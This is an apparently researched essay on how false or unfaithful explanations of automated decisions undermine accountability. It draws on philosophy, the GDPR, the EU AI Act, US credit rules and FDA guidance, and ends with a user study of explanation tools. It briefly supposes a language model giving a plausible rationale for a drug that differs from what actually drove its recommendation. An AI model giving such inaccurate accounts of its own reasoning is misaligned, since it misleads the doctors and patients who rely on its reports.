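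The tribunal might reject Rosa's appeal, since her earnings really are irregular. But it might also reconsider her whole claim, find that she qualifies and award her the benefit. So someone given a false explanation can still win an appeal. Even if Rosa wins, however, the tribunal will have corrected only one decision and learned nothing about the system.

An ombudsman later reviews 50 similar complaints. He finds that the agency recorded everyone's earnings correctly, so he closes the file. The agency faces no consequences and refuses the next honest claimant who has spent four months in hospital.

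Not every official decision needs a full explanation. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver filmed going through a red light, where a simple description of what happened is enough. But when officials use complex statistical methods to allocate benefits, people may worry that a link is missing between the accepted facts and the decision. Rosa's letter supplies the wrong link, so neither she nor the ombudsman notices that the real one is missing.

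### A "tenuous" connection

In 2021, Babic and colleagues called the connection between explainability and accountability "tenuous". The usual argument is that an explanation helps investigators retrace the steps that led to a mistake and find out who was responsible. Babic and colleagues accept this for interpretable models, but a post hoc explanation only approximates the function that drove the decision, so it can make a mistake harder to investigate.

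They add that modern systems often have several components, each of which may be a black box. Rosa's agency might use one model to read scanned documents, another to match them with official records and a third to estimate the risk of fraud. An investigator would have to explain each model and then combine the partial explanations. If each explanation had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three were right would be only 73%. If the first model misread a date, the gap in Rosa's address history might not be real, but an explanation of the third model would still treat it as a fact.

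Bovens describes a similar difficulty with people, which he calls the problem of many hands. So many officials handle a policy that outsiders can't tell who contributed what. One solution is to hold the whole organisation to account. A court could order the agency to compensate Rosa without knowing which model had failed, or why. An organisation can therefore be accountable without a faithful explanation, which is another reason to think the two are only loosely connected. But somebody still has to find the fault to fix it. Bovens also thinks it is morally better to judge individuals by what each contributed, which requires knowing what happened.

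In Babic and Cohen's parole story, a clerk finds a pattern in a judge's decisions and reports it as the judge's reason. They use the story to show that a false explanation can mislead more people than the one who asked for it. Campaigners might waste time attacking the judge's supposed reliance on high school diplomas. If defence lawyers compared their clients' cases and found that the explanations were wrong, they would stop believing any of them. Babic and Cohen call such an explanation a "moral sedative" because it only placates the prisoner. They think it would be more honest to admit that nobody knows why the judge decided as she did, and to add that her decision is defensible on several grounds.

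### Does a decision need its real reason or a good one?

This advice seems to imply that a decision can be defensible even if nobody knows what caused it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues in *Explanation and justification* that people affected by a decision mostly don't want to know its causes. If a brain scan showed which region of a loan officer's brain was instrumental in refusing a loan, that would be a true causal explanation but neither a good nor a bad reason for the refusal. The applicant wants a justification that follows the rules of her community, for instance that the bank didn't expect the loan to be profitable. Hadfield thinks people want the same when a computer makes the decision. Gillis and Simons also argue that justification should guide how societies govern algorithms, and would pay more attention to the accountability of whole systems than to technical explanations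 for individuals.

Philosophers distinguish between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of acting. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who donates blood to find out whether he has an infection that the blood service will test for. His reason explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

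A model has no motives, but Babic and Cohen use "motivating reasons" loosely for the features that cause its output. In Rosa's case, that feature was the gap in her address history. If she had earned too much to qualify, that would have been a normative reason to refuse her. Her irregular earnings were neither kind of reason, since they didn't cause the refusal and wouldn't have justified it.

The legal scholar Mathilde Cohen has argued that judges rarely need to report what actually moved them, as long as they sincerely believe that the reasons they give justify the decision. Appeal courts work in roughly this way, because they review a judge's stated reasons and not her psychology. Babic and Cohen make three points in reply to applying this argument to algorithms:

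- **Sincerity.** People who ask for someone's reason normally want the real one. If the woman in their dating example told the man she had turned down that his height was a perfectly acceptable reason, though it wasn't hers, he would think she was being too clever.
- **Prediction.** Two navy pilots fly one behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud, but tells the follower that he did so because the gap between them had grown too large. Either would have been a good reason. But the next time the cloud thickens, the follower won't slow down in time, and they may crash.
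- **Feasibility.** Judges often don't know their own motives, so it would be unfair to require them to report these. But anyone can find out what drives an interpretable model, so it is fair to demand the real reasons from an algorithm.

The story about the pilots shows that people need the real reason to predict or change a decision, but it doesn't show that they need it to judge whether the decision was right. The point about feasibility holds only where an interpretable model performs well enough, and Babic and Cohen accept that this isn't always so.

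They have since moved closer to Hadfield. With Julian Savulescu, they now argue that people affected by automated decisions need a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation. They still favour interpretable models where these are practical, and still reject LIME and SHAP. These methods are meant to find motivating reasons and usually fail. They don't produce good normative reasons either, because fitting a surrogate involves no moral reasoning. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu think humans should generally write the justifications.

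### A decision driven by race

Justification is harder to separate from causes when a decision has an unlawful cause but a lawful reason is also available. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for a loan, and each has missed one payment. The bank's model refuses 60 of the Black applicants and 20 of the white ones. If it had ignored race, it would have refused 20 from each group, so it refused 40 Black applicants because of their race. The bank tells everyone it refuses that the reason was the missed payment. All of them did miss a payment, and this is a lawful reason to refuse a loan.

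Babic and Cohen describe a similar case, in which a racist judge gives Black defendants longer sentences, citing their lack of remorse, but never uses this reason against white defendants. Each sentence may look justified on its own, and the discrimination shows only when someone compares them.

As Babic and Cohen describe Hadfield's view, a bank may give any legitimate reason that fits the data, so all these letters would be acceptable. But in her own article, Hadfield asks for more. She says people want to know that a decision "did not turn on illegitimate factors", and that causes matter when they are relevant to a rule about how such decisions can be made. A ban on racial discrimination is such a rule. Hadfield would therefore also object to the 40 letters, and she disagrees with Babic and Cohen less than their summary suggests.

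The example is a bigger problem for Babic, Cohen and Savulescu. They compare a black box to a trial judge whose real motives don't matter on appeal, but admit in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter. Racial bias seems to be the same sort of exception. If so, a good normative reason isn't always enough to justify a decision, because the real reason sometimes matters too.

They could reply that a justification also has to cover the overall pattern of outcomes. In one of their examples, an algorithm gives the first 50 places in a queue for kidneys to white patients in their fifties in poor health, and the next 50 to Black patients in their twenties in good health. They think it would be hard to justify this to a Black patient in 57th place. The bank would similarly have to justify its refusal rates of 60% and 20%.

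But a pattern appears only across many cases, and a single applicant sees only her own letter. The refusal rates also wouldn't identify the 40 people who should have got loans. To find them, someone would have to investigate what caused each refusal by changing the race recorded in each file, along with anything that stands in for race, such as postcode, and running the model again.

It still requires much less than a full explanation of the model. An overseer enforcing a ban on using race has to know whether race made a difference, but not how the model weighed income against debt. Rosa's tribunal could decide whether she qualified for the benefit without knowing anything about the model. What an explanation must reveal therefore depends on the rule the forum is applying. As Nicholson Price points out in a review for the law website Jotwell, a false explanation doesn't help enforce a rule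 that bans certain reasons.

### Who gets the blame?

How much blame people deserve often depends on why they acted. Babic and Cohen imagine a doctor who orders unnecessary tests to make money and happens to discover a rare tumour. He deserves blame, even though the patient benefited. By contrast, a doctor who removes a growth because she has strong evidence of cancer acts well, even if the growth turns out to be harmless. Anyone who accepts a false account of why a decision was made may therefore blame the wrong people, or blame them for the wrong thing.

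*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that post hoc explanations can shift blame away from a system's designers, and that some of it may fall on the software. When software appears to give reasons, people may think it has intentions, and they tend to blame agents who cause harm intentionally. The paper cites research in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges.

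However, they acknowledge that people blame AI systems whether or not the systems are explainable. The claim that explanations increase this blame is a plausible inference from research on how people judge each other. If it is right, it matters for accountability in Bovens's sense, because people who blame only the software are blaming something that can't pay compensation or resign.

A counterfactual explanation can also shift blame onto the people affected by a decision, by making the outcome seem to have been under their control. Rosa and her family might conclude from her letter that she should have found steadier work. Lima and colleagues argue that this control is often illusory, either because the explanation is misleading or because people can't act on it. For example, telling someone that she had too little collateral for a loan doesn't help her get more.

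An operator can also be blamed for a system that she barely controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Lima and colleagues also note that users may take on designers' responsibility because they are closer to the harmful decision, but leave this question to future work.

An explanation could make an operator's position worse. Suppose a caseworker read that Rosa's earnings were irregular, checked that this was true and approved the refusal. Her managers could then say that she saw the reason and failed to question it, whereas without an explanation she could have said that she had no means of checking the model. But the explanation gave her no more control over the mistake, because she was not shown the gap in Rosa's address history.

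Lima and colleagues don't test whether explanations shift blame in these ways. Researchers could test this by describing the same harmful decision to three groups of people, giving one group a faithful explanation, another an unfaithful one and the third none. Each group would then divide the blame among the designers, the agency, the caseworker, the claimant and the software. If the unfaithful explanation moved more blame away from the designers than the faithful one did, that would show that the content of an explanation, not just its presence, affects blame.

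Lima and colleagues think designers should usually take responsibility, because they profit from the system and can best afford to compensate people, though others may share that responsibility. Organisations can also deliberately produce misleading explanations.

### Making sense of what happened

People may want an explanation even if they don't intend to appeal or blame anyone. In *Hidden Risks*, Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) argue that AI systems increase the risk of "hermeneutic harm", the emotional and psychological pain of being unable for a long time to make sense of something that happened. This is usually a secondary harm, as when someone is mugged and then traumatised by the mugging.

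They draw on psychological research into how people make sense of events. An event troubles people when their picture of it clashes with their general expectations about the world, and they can resolve the clash by changing either the picture or the expectations. A well-qualified applicant whom a company rejects without an interview might decide that his application was weaker than he thought, or that employers are less fair. If the company tells him that its AI system weighed a huge number of factors and nobody can say which ones mattered, he may be unable to reach either conclusion.

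An explanation doesn't necessarily help. In another of their examples, a bank's system refuses a small-business owner a loan, and the bank sends her an enormous data file that she can't interpret. They contrast this with a bank manager who invites her in, explains the decision honestly and answers her objections. She might then come to terms with the refusal even if she still disagreed, partly because the manager treated her with respect.

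Rebera and colleagues say that truth is secondary for making sense of an event, provided the account is coherent and fits the person's other beliefs. This seems to imply that a comforting false explanation could help someone make sense of what happened. Rosa knows her earnings are irregular, so the letter fits what she already believes and she may stop wondering about it.

But Rebera and colleagues also require the account to be durable, and a false one may not last. If Rosa later meets a claimant with equally irregular earnings whose claim the agency approved, she will have to make sense of both the refusal and the misleading letter. Rebera and colleagues warn that a compelling but inaccurate account might make the harm worse.

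One of their real examples also suggests that some people need the truth. Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered under apartheid, told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission that her family wanted to forgive but didn't know whom to forgive. A false name might have given her a coherent story, but she would have forgiven the wrong person.

A false explanation can get in the way of accountability even if it comforts someone for the rest of her life. Rosa is less likely to appeal once the refusal makes sense to her, and if most claimants react the same way, the ombudsman may never receive enough complaints to start an investigation. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu warn that justifications can similarly suppress criticism by serving as an "opiate for the masses".

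People can sometimes come to terms with an event without an explanation. Rebera and colleagues point out that even calling it bad luck, or inexplicable, may help. The agency could therefore tell Rosa honestly that it doesn't know why its system flagged her claim. That probably isn't enough by itself, since the rejected job applicant got much the same answer and was left struggling. Rosa would also need someone who could review her claim and either justify the refusal or reverse it.

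## Do legal rights to an explanation secure real understanding?

Rosa's agency wrote to her that it had refused her claim because of her irregular earnings, when the real reason was a gap in her address history. Whether such a letter breaks the law depends on the wording of the duty to explain. A law can exclude false explanations by requiring the actual reasons. Babic and Cohen cite a Canadian bill from 2022, which never passed, that would have required "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". Other laws are worded more vaguely, and a convincing letter that gives the wrong reason might satisfy them.

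### A refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation's fully automated decision seriously affects them. Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Sandra Wachter and two colleagues argued in 2017 that it didn't. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that it does.

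In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month based on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. A court in Vienna later saw clear signs that this information was false. The score indicated very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay even €10 a month.

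The city authority responsible for enforcing CK's rights had nevertheless decided that the company had explained enough. So an official may accept an explanation even when it contradicts the decision it is meant to explain.

### What the court required

The CJEU ruled that people like CK are entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. If the Vienna court confirms that a different assessment led to the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached that assessment. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would therefore break the law. Rosa's letter would not meet the requirement, because it described a surrogate's rule that her agency had never applied to her claim.

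The Vienna court's expert wanted the company to hand over its formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and a year's worth of scores from the same calculation so that she could check it. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even a perfectly accurate formula would help few people work out what had counted against them. The CJEU therefore requires both the accuracy that Trout cared about and the usability that de Regt thought an explanation also needs.

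A company that uses a black-box model may find it hard to provide both. The court held that a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it, but did not discuss methods such as LIME or SHAP. If a surrogate relies on facts the model never used, it clearly doesn't describe the procedure actually applied. A surrogate that closely matches the model around the applicant's case, and comes with a statement of its limits, might be acceptable, but the court did not decide this.

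The court did suggest that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result, which is what a counterfactual explanation does. For example, Dun & Bradstreet could truthfully tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years, but she might wrongly conclude that her age and sex had made no difference. The judgment reduces this risk by requiring that people can understand which of their data the company used. The press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must be able to understand *how* the company used those data, but it isn't binding.

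The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation is accurate. The CJEU didn't give her a separate right to check it. If a company says the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Data protection authorities can also demand any information they need for their work, so an authority could compare an explanation with the model. But the judgment doesn't require anyone to do this before the company sends the explanation.

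The GDPR's wording may still change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, but they were not yet law in August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Suppose a loan officer reads a model's recommendation, considers it properly and refuses the loan herself. The GDPR right may not help the applicant, because a person made the decision. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act fills this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many that assess people for loans, jobs or public benefits. It doesn't cover most medical AI devices, which are on a different list of high-risk products.

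Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a consolidated text from July 2026, the person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't explicitly require the reasons the system actually used. The bank might write, "Our system rated your application as high risk, and our officer refused it because of your low income." If low income was the officer's reason, the letter correctly describes both the system's role and her decision. But the model may have based its rating on the applicant's postcode, and the applicant wouldn't know this.

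A court might well reject such a letter. The CJEU has already interpreted "meaningful" in the GDPR strictly, and could do the same here. The European consumer organisation BEUC also favours a strict reading. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to recognise a violation of their rights, and should include the specific data used. But BEUC is a campaigning organisation, and the wording of Article 86 is less clear than the CJEU's phrase "actually applied".

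### What the 2026 amendment postponed

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act and postponed most duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

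Article 86 is in a different chapter and isn't among the postponed provisions. It has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date that Holistic AI's *Article 113* confirms in the amended text. In practice, though, it may not help many people yet, for two reasons:

- The rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are among the postponed provisions, so a bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.
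- The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before their start date only if their design later changes significantly. A bank could argue that this exempts it from Article 86 for any system it uses today.

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. On the bank's reading, an agency like Rosa's could have nearly four more years before it had to give anyone an explanation under the AI Act.

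### Human oversight and automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the people who supervise a high-risk system, such as loan officers or doctors. Unusually, it requires understanding rather than just an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply the system in a way that lets its overseers properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, correctly interpret its output, override it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

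In principle, Article 14 forbids a provider to rely on an explanation that gives overseers ersatz understanding. If an explanation misleads a loan officer about how to read the model's scores, the provider hasn't enabled her to interpret them correctly. But under the article, correct interpretation should also take into account the "interpretation tools and methods available", and those tools may cause the misunderstanding. A provider could supply a SHAP display and a warning about automation bias, and then declare that it had complied. Chromik and colleagues found that people can overrate their understanding even when they have a SHAP display.

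Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test whether overseers have understood. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with experiments on actual overseers. Checklists are simple but may miss ineffective oversight, while experiments take much more work. For example, a checklist might record that the provider included a warning, whereas an experiment could give overseers some wrong outputs and count how many they overruled.

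The duty to make people aware of automation bias is weak for another reason. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that the duty falls mainly on providers and is hard to enforce, and argues that it doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the context of its use cause the bias. For example, a provider can warn a hospital about the bias, but the hospital decides how much time a doctor has to check each result. A warning also doesn't make results easier to check, and easier checking is what reduced overreliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments.

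Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can make exceptions for police and border control. This rule makes people check the output, whether or not they understand the system.

Article 14 is among the postponed provisions. The same amendment also weakened a duty that already applies. The AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the knowledge needed to make informed decisions about AI. Organisations now only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they are explicitly not required to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. They can comply by running a training course, even if nobody learns much from it.

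### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Lenders in the United States had to explain refusals long before they used neural networks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle an applicant to the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can't just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach the required score. Such statements are close to placebic explanations, because they tell her little beyond the fact that the lender refused her.

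The official commentary on Regulation B also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored", even if the applicant can't see why a factor matters. If a model rejected an applicant because of the age of her car, the lender must say so, even though low income might sound like a more sensible reason.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to AI in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), telling lenders that they may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB added that lenders who use post hoc explanations must be able to validate the explanations' accuracy, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. Babic and Cohen make a similar argument.

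A second circular, 2023-03, warned lenders against ticking whichever reason on a sample form comes closest to the real one. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even though profession and income are related. Rosa's letter had the same kind of flaw.

Neither circular is still in effect. The CFPB withdrew the first on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) shows that the second was on the same list. A summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault suggests that the CFPB's reasons were general. The bureau held that even lawful guidance should be withdrawn, and reissued only if needed to reduce compliance burdens.

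The withdrawal changed neither the Act nor Regulation B, so lenders must still give accurate reasons, and a lender that names a factor its model never used still breaks the rules. But the regulator's explicit warning about post hoc explanations is gone, and some lenders may now be more willing to rely on SHAP without checking it.

Accurate reasons can still leave an applicant with little understanding. Under the commentary, a lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her, so it can just give "length of residence" as a reason. She can't tell from this whether another six months at the same address would have got her the loan.

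The commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the main reasons. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for income and 12 for time in her job:

| | Income | Time in job |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 10 | 12 |
| Average for people who just passed | 15 | 20 |
| Average for all applicants | 25 | 22 |

She falls furthest short on time in her job when compared with people who just passed (8 points, versus 5 for income), but on income when compared with all applicants (15 points, versus 10 for time in her job). The commentary allows the lender to use either comparison. Both factors counted against her, but the lender's choice of comparison may determine which one she tries to change.

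In his Jotwell review, Nicholson Price suggests that another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, relies on models that people can understand. The Act requires the disclosure of up to four key factors that lowered a person's credit score. It doesn't ban black boxes, but disclosing these factors accurately is much easier with an interpretable model.

### Software that a doctor can check

The United States also rewards developers for making medical software easy to check. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises doctors from the legal definition of a medical device, so developers don't have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that this software works before selling it.

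The software must meet four conditions. One is that it doesn't analyse medical images or certain signals from the body, so a program that looks for pneumonia on X-rays remains a device however well its results are explained. The fourth condition matters most here. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, the software's purpose must include enabling a doctor to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

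The latest guidance is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's intended use, the patients it is for and the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. A doctor who learns that the developers tested the software only on adults has good reason not to rely on it for a child. But these disclosures don't explain why the software recommended a particular drug for a particular patient.

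A plausible but unfaithful explanation might satisfy the fourth condition, depending on what "basis" means. Suppose a language model recommends a drug and writes that the patient's kidney function rules out the alternative. The doctor can check this against his test results and a medical guideline. By doing so, she reviews the basis if "basis" means the medical case for the drug, but not if it means whatever led the model to recommend it, which may be something else. The guidance doesn't settle which meaning applies to AI, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes it as silent on the subject.

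Reading "basis" as the medical argument for a drug would make some sense, since a doctor mainly needs to know whether the drug is right for her patient. But this reading relies on her noticing when the argument is bad, which the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment did not always do.

Under the FDA's 2026 guidance, software for time-critical decisions may fail the fourth condition, because a doctor may not have time to review the basis for its advice independently. But Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", which leaves developers to guess whether, for example, a decision that must be made within an hour counts.

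The condition also depends on what the developer intends, not on what doctors do. The FDA could learn what doctors do by watching them use the software, but the law doesn't require this. Babic and colleagues prefer clinical trials, but under the exemption, a developer who makes software checkable may not have to show the FDA that it works.

### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | Must it be accurate? | Does anyone have to test understanding? |
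|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, right to meaningful information | The person affected | Yes, it must describe the procedure actually applied | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Probably, but the text doesn't say so | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Staff who oversee the system | Yes, insofar as they must be able to interpret outputs correctly | No |
| US credit rules | The refused applicant | Yes, it must name factors actually considered or scored | No |
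| US exemption for clinical software | The doctor | Unclear, since "basis" could mean the medical case | No |

The GDPR and the US credit rules guard best against ersatz understanding, because a company that gives a plausible but false reason breaks them. Of these rules, only Article 14 requires providers to make real understanding possible, so it may eventually do more. But until someone has to test for that understanding, a provider could appear to comply by giving overseers a tool that only makes them feel they understand. Article 86 and the clinical software exemption are the easiest to satisfy with a convincing account that leaves out what drove the system's output.

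Even the GDPR and the credit rules, which protect people against false explanations, don't keep them from reading too much into true ones. An applicant who is correctly told that "length of residence" was a reason for the lender's decision may still believe she knows how the lender scores people.

Enforcement also depends partly on complaints. CK had good reason to pursue her case because Dun & Bradstreet had sent her an excellent score after the phone company refused her. Rosa had no such reason to doubt her letter. Regulators can investigate without a complaint, but when they don't, a false explanation is less likely to be caught the more convincing it is.

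## What can be done when a system is not understood?

A law can forbid a false explanation, but it can't make a black box easier to understand. An organisation can choose a simpler model, or accept that nobody understands the system and rely on tests of how well it works. It can also give people better explanations, either of the system or of the organisation behind it. Each of these has drawbacks, and none suits every purpose.

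### Using an interpretable model

The most direct remedy is to use a model whose rule people can understand. If Rosa's agency had scored fraud risk by adding up points for a few factors, a caseworker would have seen that the gap in her address history added points and could have asked her about it.

The main objection to simple models is that they may make more mistakes. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rudin's evidence that simple models do about as well comes mainly from tables of meaningful facts, and Babic and colleagues accept that simple models may lose little accuracy there, but expect a real loss with images and genetic sequences. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, go further and ask whether insisting on interpretable algorithms would defeat the purpose of having AI. A hospital or bank can train both kinds of model on its own data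 and compare their errors without settling the general question.

Some designs let people understand part of a system. Afroogh and colleagues count concept bottleneck models as interpretable neural networks. Such a network might first predict whether a mole has an irregular border or several colours, then combine these predictions using a simple rule. A doctor can check each prediction against the photograph, but she still can't see how the network detects an irregular border.

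People can misread an interpretable model too. Afroogh and colleagues describe a loan model that uses age only to adjust other facts about borrowers for the effects of age. If the model were a simple weighted sum, a loan officer could understand exactly how age changed the score and still wrongly conclude that age predicts who will repay.

How much accuracy is worth giving up for openness depends on the decision. Babic and colleagues contrast detecting irregular heartbeats, where accuracy matters more, with allocating scarce dialysis machines, where openness matters more. Suppose 100 patients have an irregular heartbeat, and a neural network finds 95 of them while an interpretable model finds 85. Choosing the interpretable model would leave ten more people undiagnosed.

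Unlike diagnosing an irregular heartbeat, giving one patient a dialysis machine may leave another without one. The patient who goes without can fairly ask what rule the hospital followed.

A hospital might use a black box to estimate how badly damaged patients' kidneys are, and publish a rule that gives dialysis machines to the patients with the worst estimates. Everyone would know how the hospital allocates the machines, but a patient who just missed the cut-off couldn't find out why her estimated damage was so low. This seems acceptable only if doctors can check the estimate in some other way.

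### Relying on tests, as with drugs

Doctors already use treatments that nobody fully understands. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which patients have taken safely for decades although scientists can't completely explain how it works. Babic and colleagues think medical AI is like what economists call a credence good, which people use because they trust someone else's assessment of it. They want regulators to ask how well a system performs when its intended users use it.

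Durán and Jongsma defend this approach with a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing an output if a reliable process produced it, even if she can't follow that process. For example, she can trust a chemotherapy dose from a system that she has good reason to think reliable. They draw on four kinds of evidence of reliability:

- **Verification and validation**, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
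- **Robustness analysis**, which checks whether a result reflects the core features of a model or is an accident of how its makers built it.
- **A track record** of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- **Expert knowledge**, which includes experts' judgements of the system.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, has since extended the theory to algorithms across the sciences.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that an explanation only moves the problem to a second algorithm. A doctor has no better reason to believe that the algorithm behind a heatmap shows how the first one works than to trust the first one's results. This is right about a doctor who sees only the heatmap, but it is less convincing about developers, who can test an explanation by changing the image and running the model again.

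Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors can be justified in believing a reliable output without being justified in acting on it. In one of their examples, a system detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects.

In practice, the comparison with drugs is too favourable to AI. Drugs usually have to pass clinical trials, but Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the US market by a route that usually requires no trial, only evidence that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Patients and doctors can also often see whether a drug is working, for instance by measuring blood pressure, but if an AI system misses a tumour, there may be no sign of the mistake for months.

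### What an average leaves out

A trial measures how often a system is right, but a doctor wants to know whether it is right about the patient in front of her. Suppose a system is right about 950 of 1,000 patients. It might be right about 880 of the 900 without a heart implant (98%) but only 70 of the 100 with one (70%). A doctor who knows only that the system is 95% accurate will trust it too much when her patient has an implant.

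Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring separate results for different groups of patients and different hospitals. Durán and Jongsma themselves point out that Watson for Oncology, a system that advised on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Afroogh and colleagues describe models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that turned out to be picking up patterns in how the hospital worked. These models might have done well in a trial at that hospital but worse at one with different routines.

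The results remain averages however finely a developer divides them. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) accepts that evidence about a population can inform a forecast about one person, but argues that an institution must also justify applying that evidence to her. For example, even if an employer's test predicts well which applicants will stay in a job, a low score doesn't show that a particular applicant lacks diligence.

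Developers can also try to assess each output separately. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes certificates that describe how well supported a single recommendation is, based on how a language model behaves. But the same recommendation may get a different certificate if another model supplies the evidence. *AI's new prescription* (Shryock, 2026) reports on an MIT framework that warns doctors when a medical model is more certain than its evidence justifies, and then suggests a particular test or specialist. If these warnings were reliable, a doctor would find them useful even if she didn't know how the model worked.

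Holm (2023) has a different objection in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. He accepts that tested accuracy may be enough for some decisions, but thinks doctors need an explanation when they and their patients are supposed to decide together. In his example, an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why it recommends this operation over the alternatives.

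A patient whose doctor uses an AI system that recommends surgery needs reasons for that advice, but a post hoc explanation may not supply them. A list of the features that raised the system's score for surgery wouldn't show how much surgery would improve her chances of survival. Her doctor might do better to look for trials that compare the treatments. If no such trials exist, an explanation of the model could make the advice sound better supported than it is.

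### Explanations that state their limits

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied what happens when people want to know something they can't learn from an explanation. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning, who saw explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. These included a SHAP chart and a set of response curves, each showing how one applicant's score would change if a single fact about him changed.

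The participants mostly read the explanations correctly, but they rarely noticed when an explanation lacked the information they needed. All nine used the curves to judge which facts had mattered most to the applicant's score. One thought on-time payments had mattered most because their curve was the steepest. But a steep curve only shows that changing the payment record would change the score a lot. If the applicant's record was average, it may have contributed almost nothing to the gap between his score and the average one.

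Giving people several explanations at once did not reliably correct such mistakes. Some people kept using their favourite explanation and treated the others as confirmation. A chatbot that gave people the right explanation often failed to correct their mistakes too, because it didn't tell them what was wrong with their original inference.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot called the Explanation Navigator. When a user's current explanation can't answer their question, the chatbot tells them why and then shows them an explanation that can. They tested it on 316 people. Some saw SHAP charts and others saw response curves. Within each group, a third got only the explanation and a short note about it, a third used a chatbot that only disclosed the explanation's limits, and a third used the full Navigator.

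The chatbots were then switched off, and everyone answered ten questions about new applicants. The explanation gave enough information to answer four of them. For the other six, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits disclosed | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP chart, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
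| Response curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

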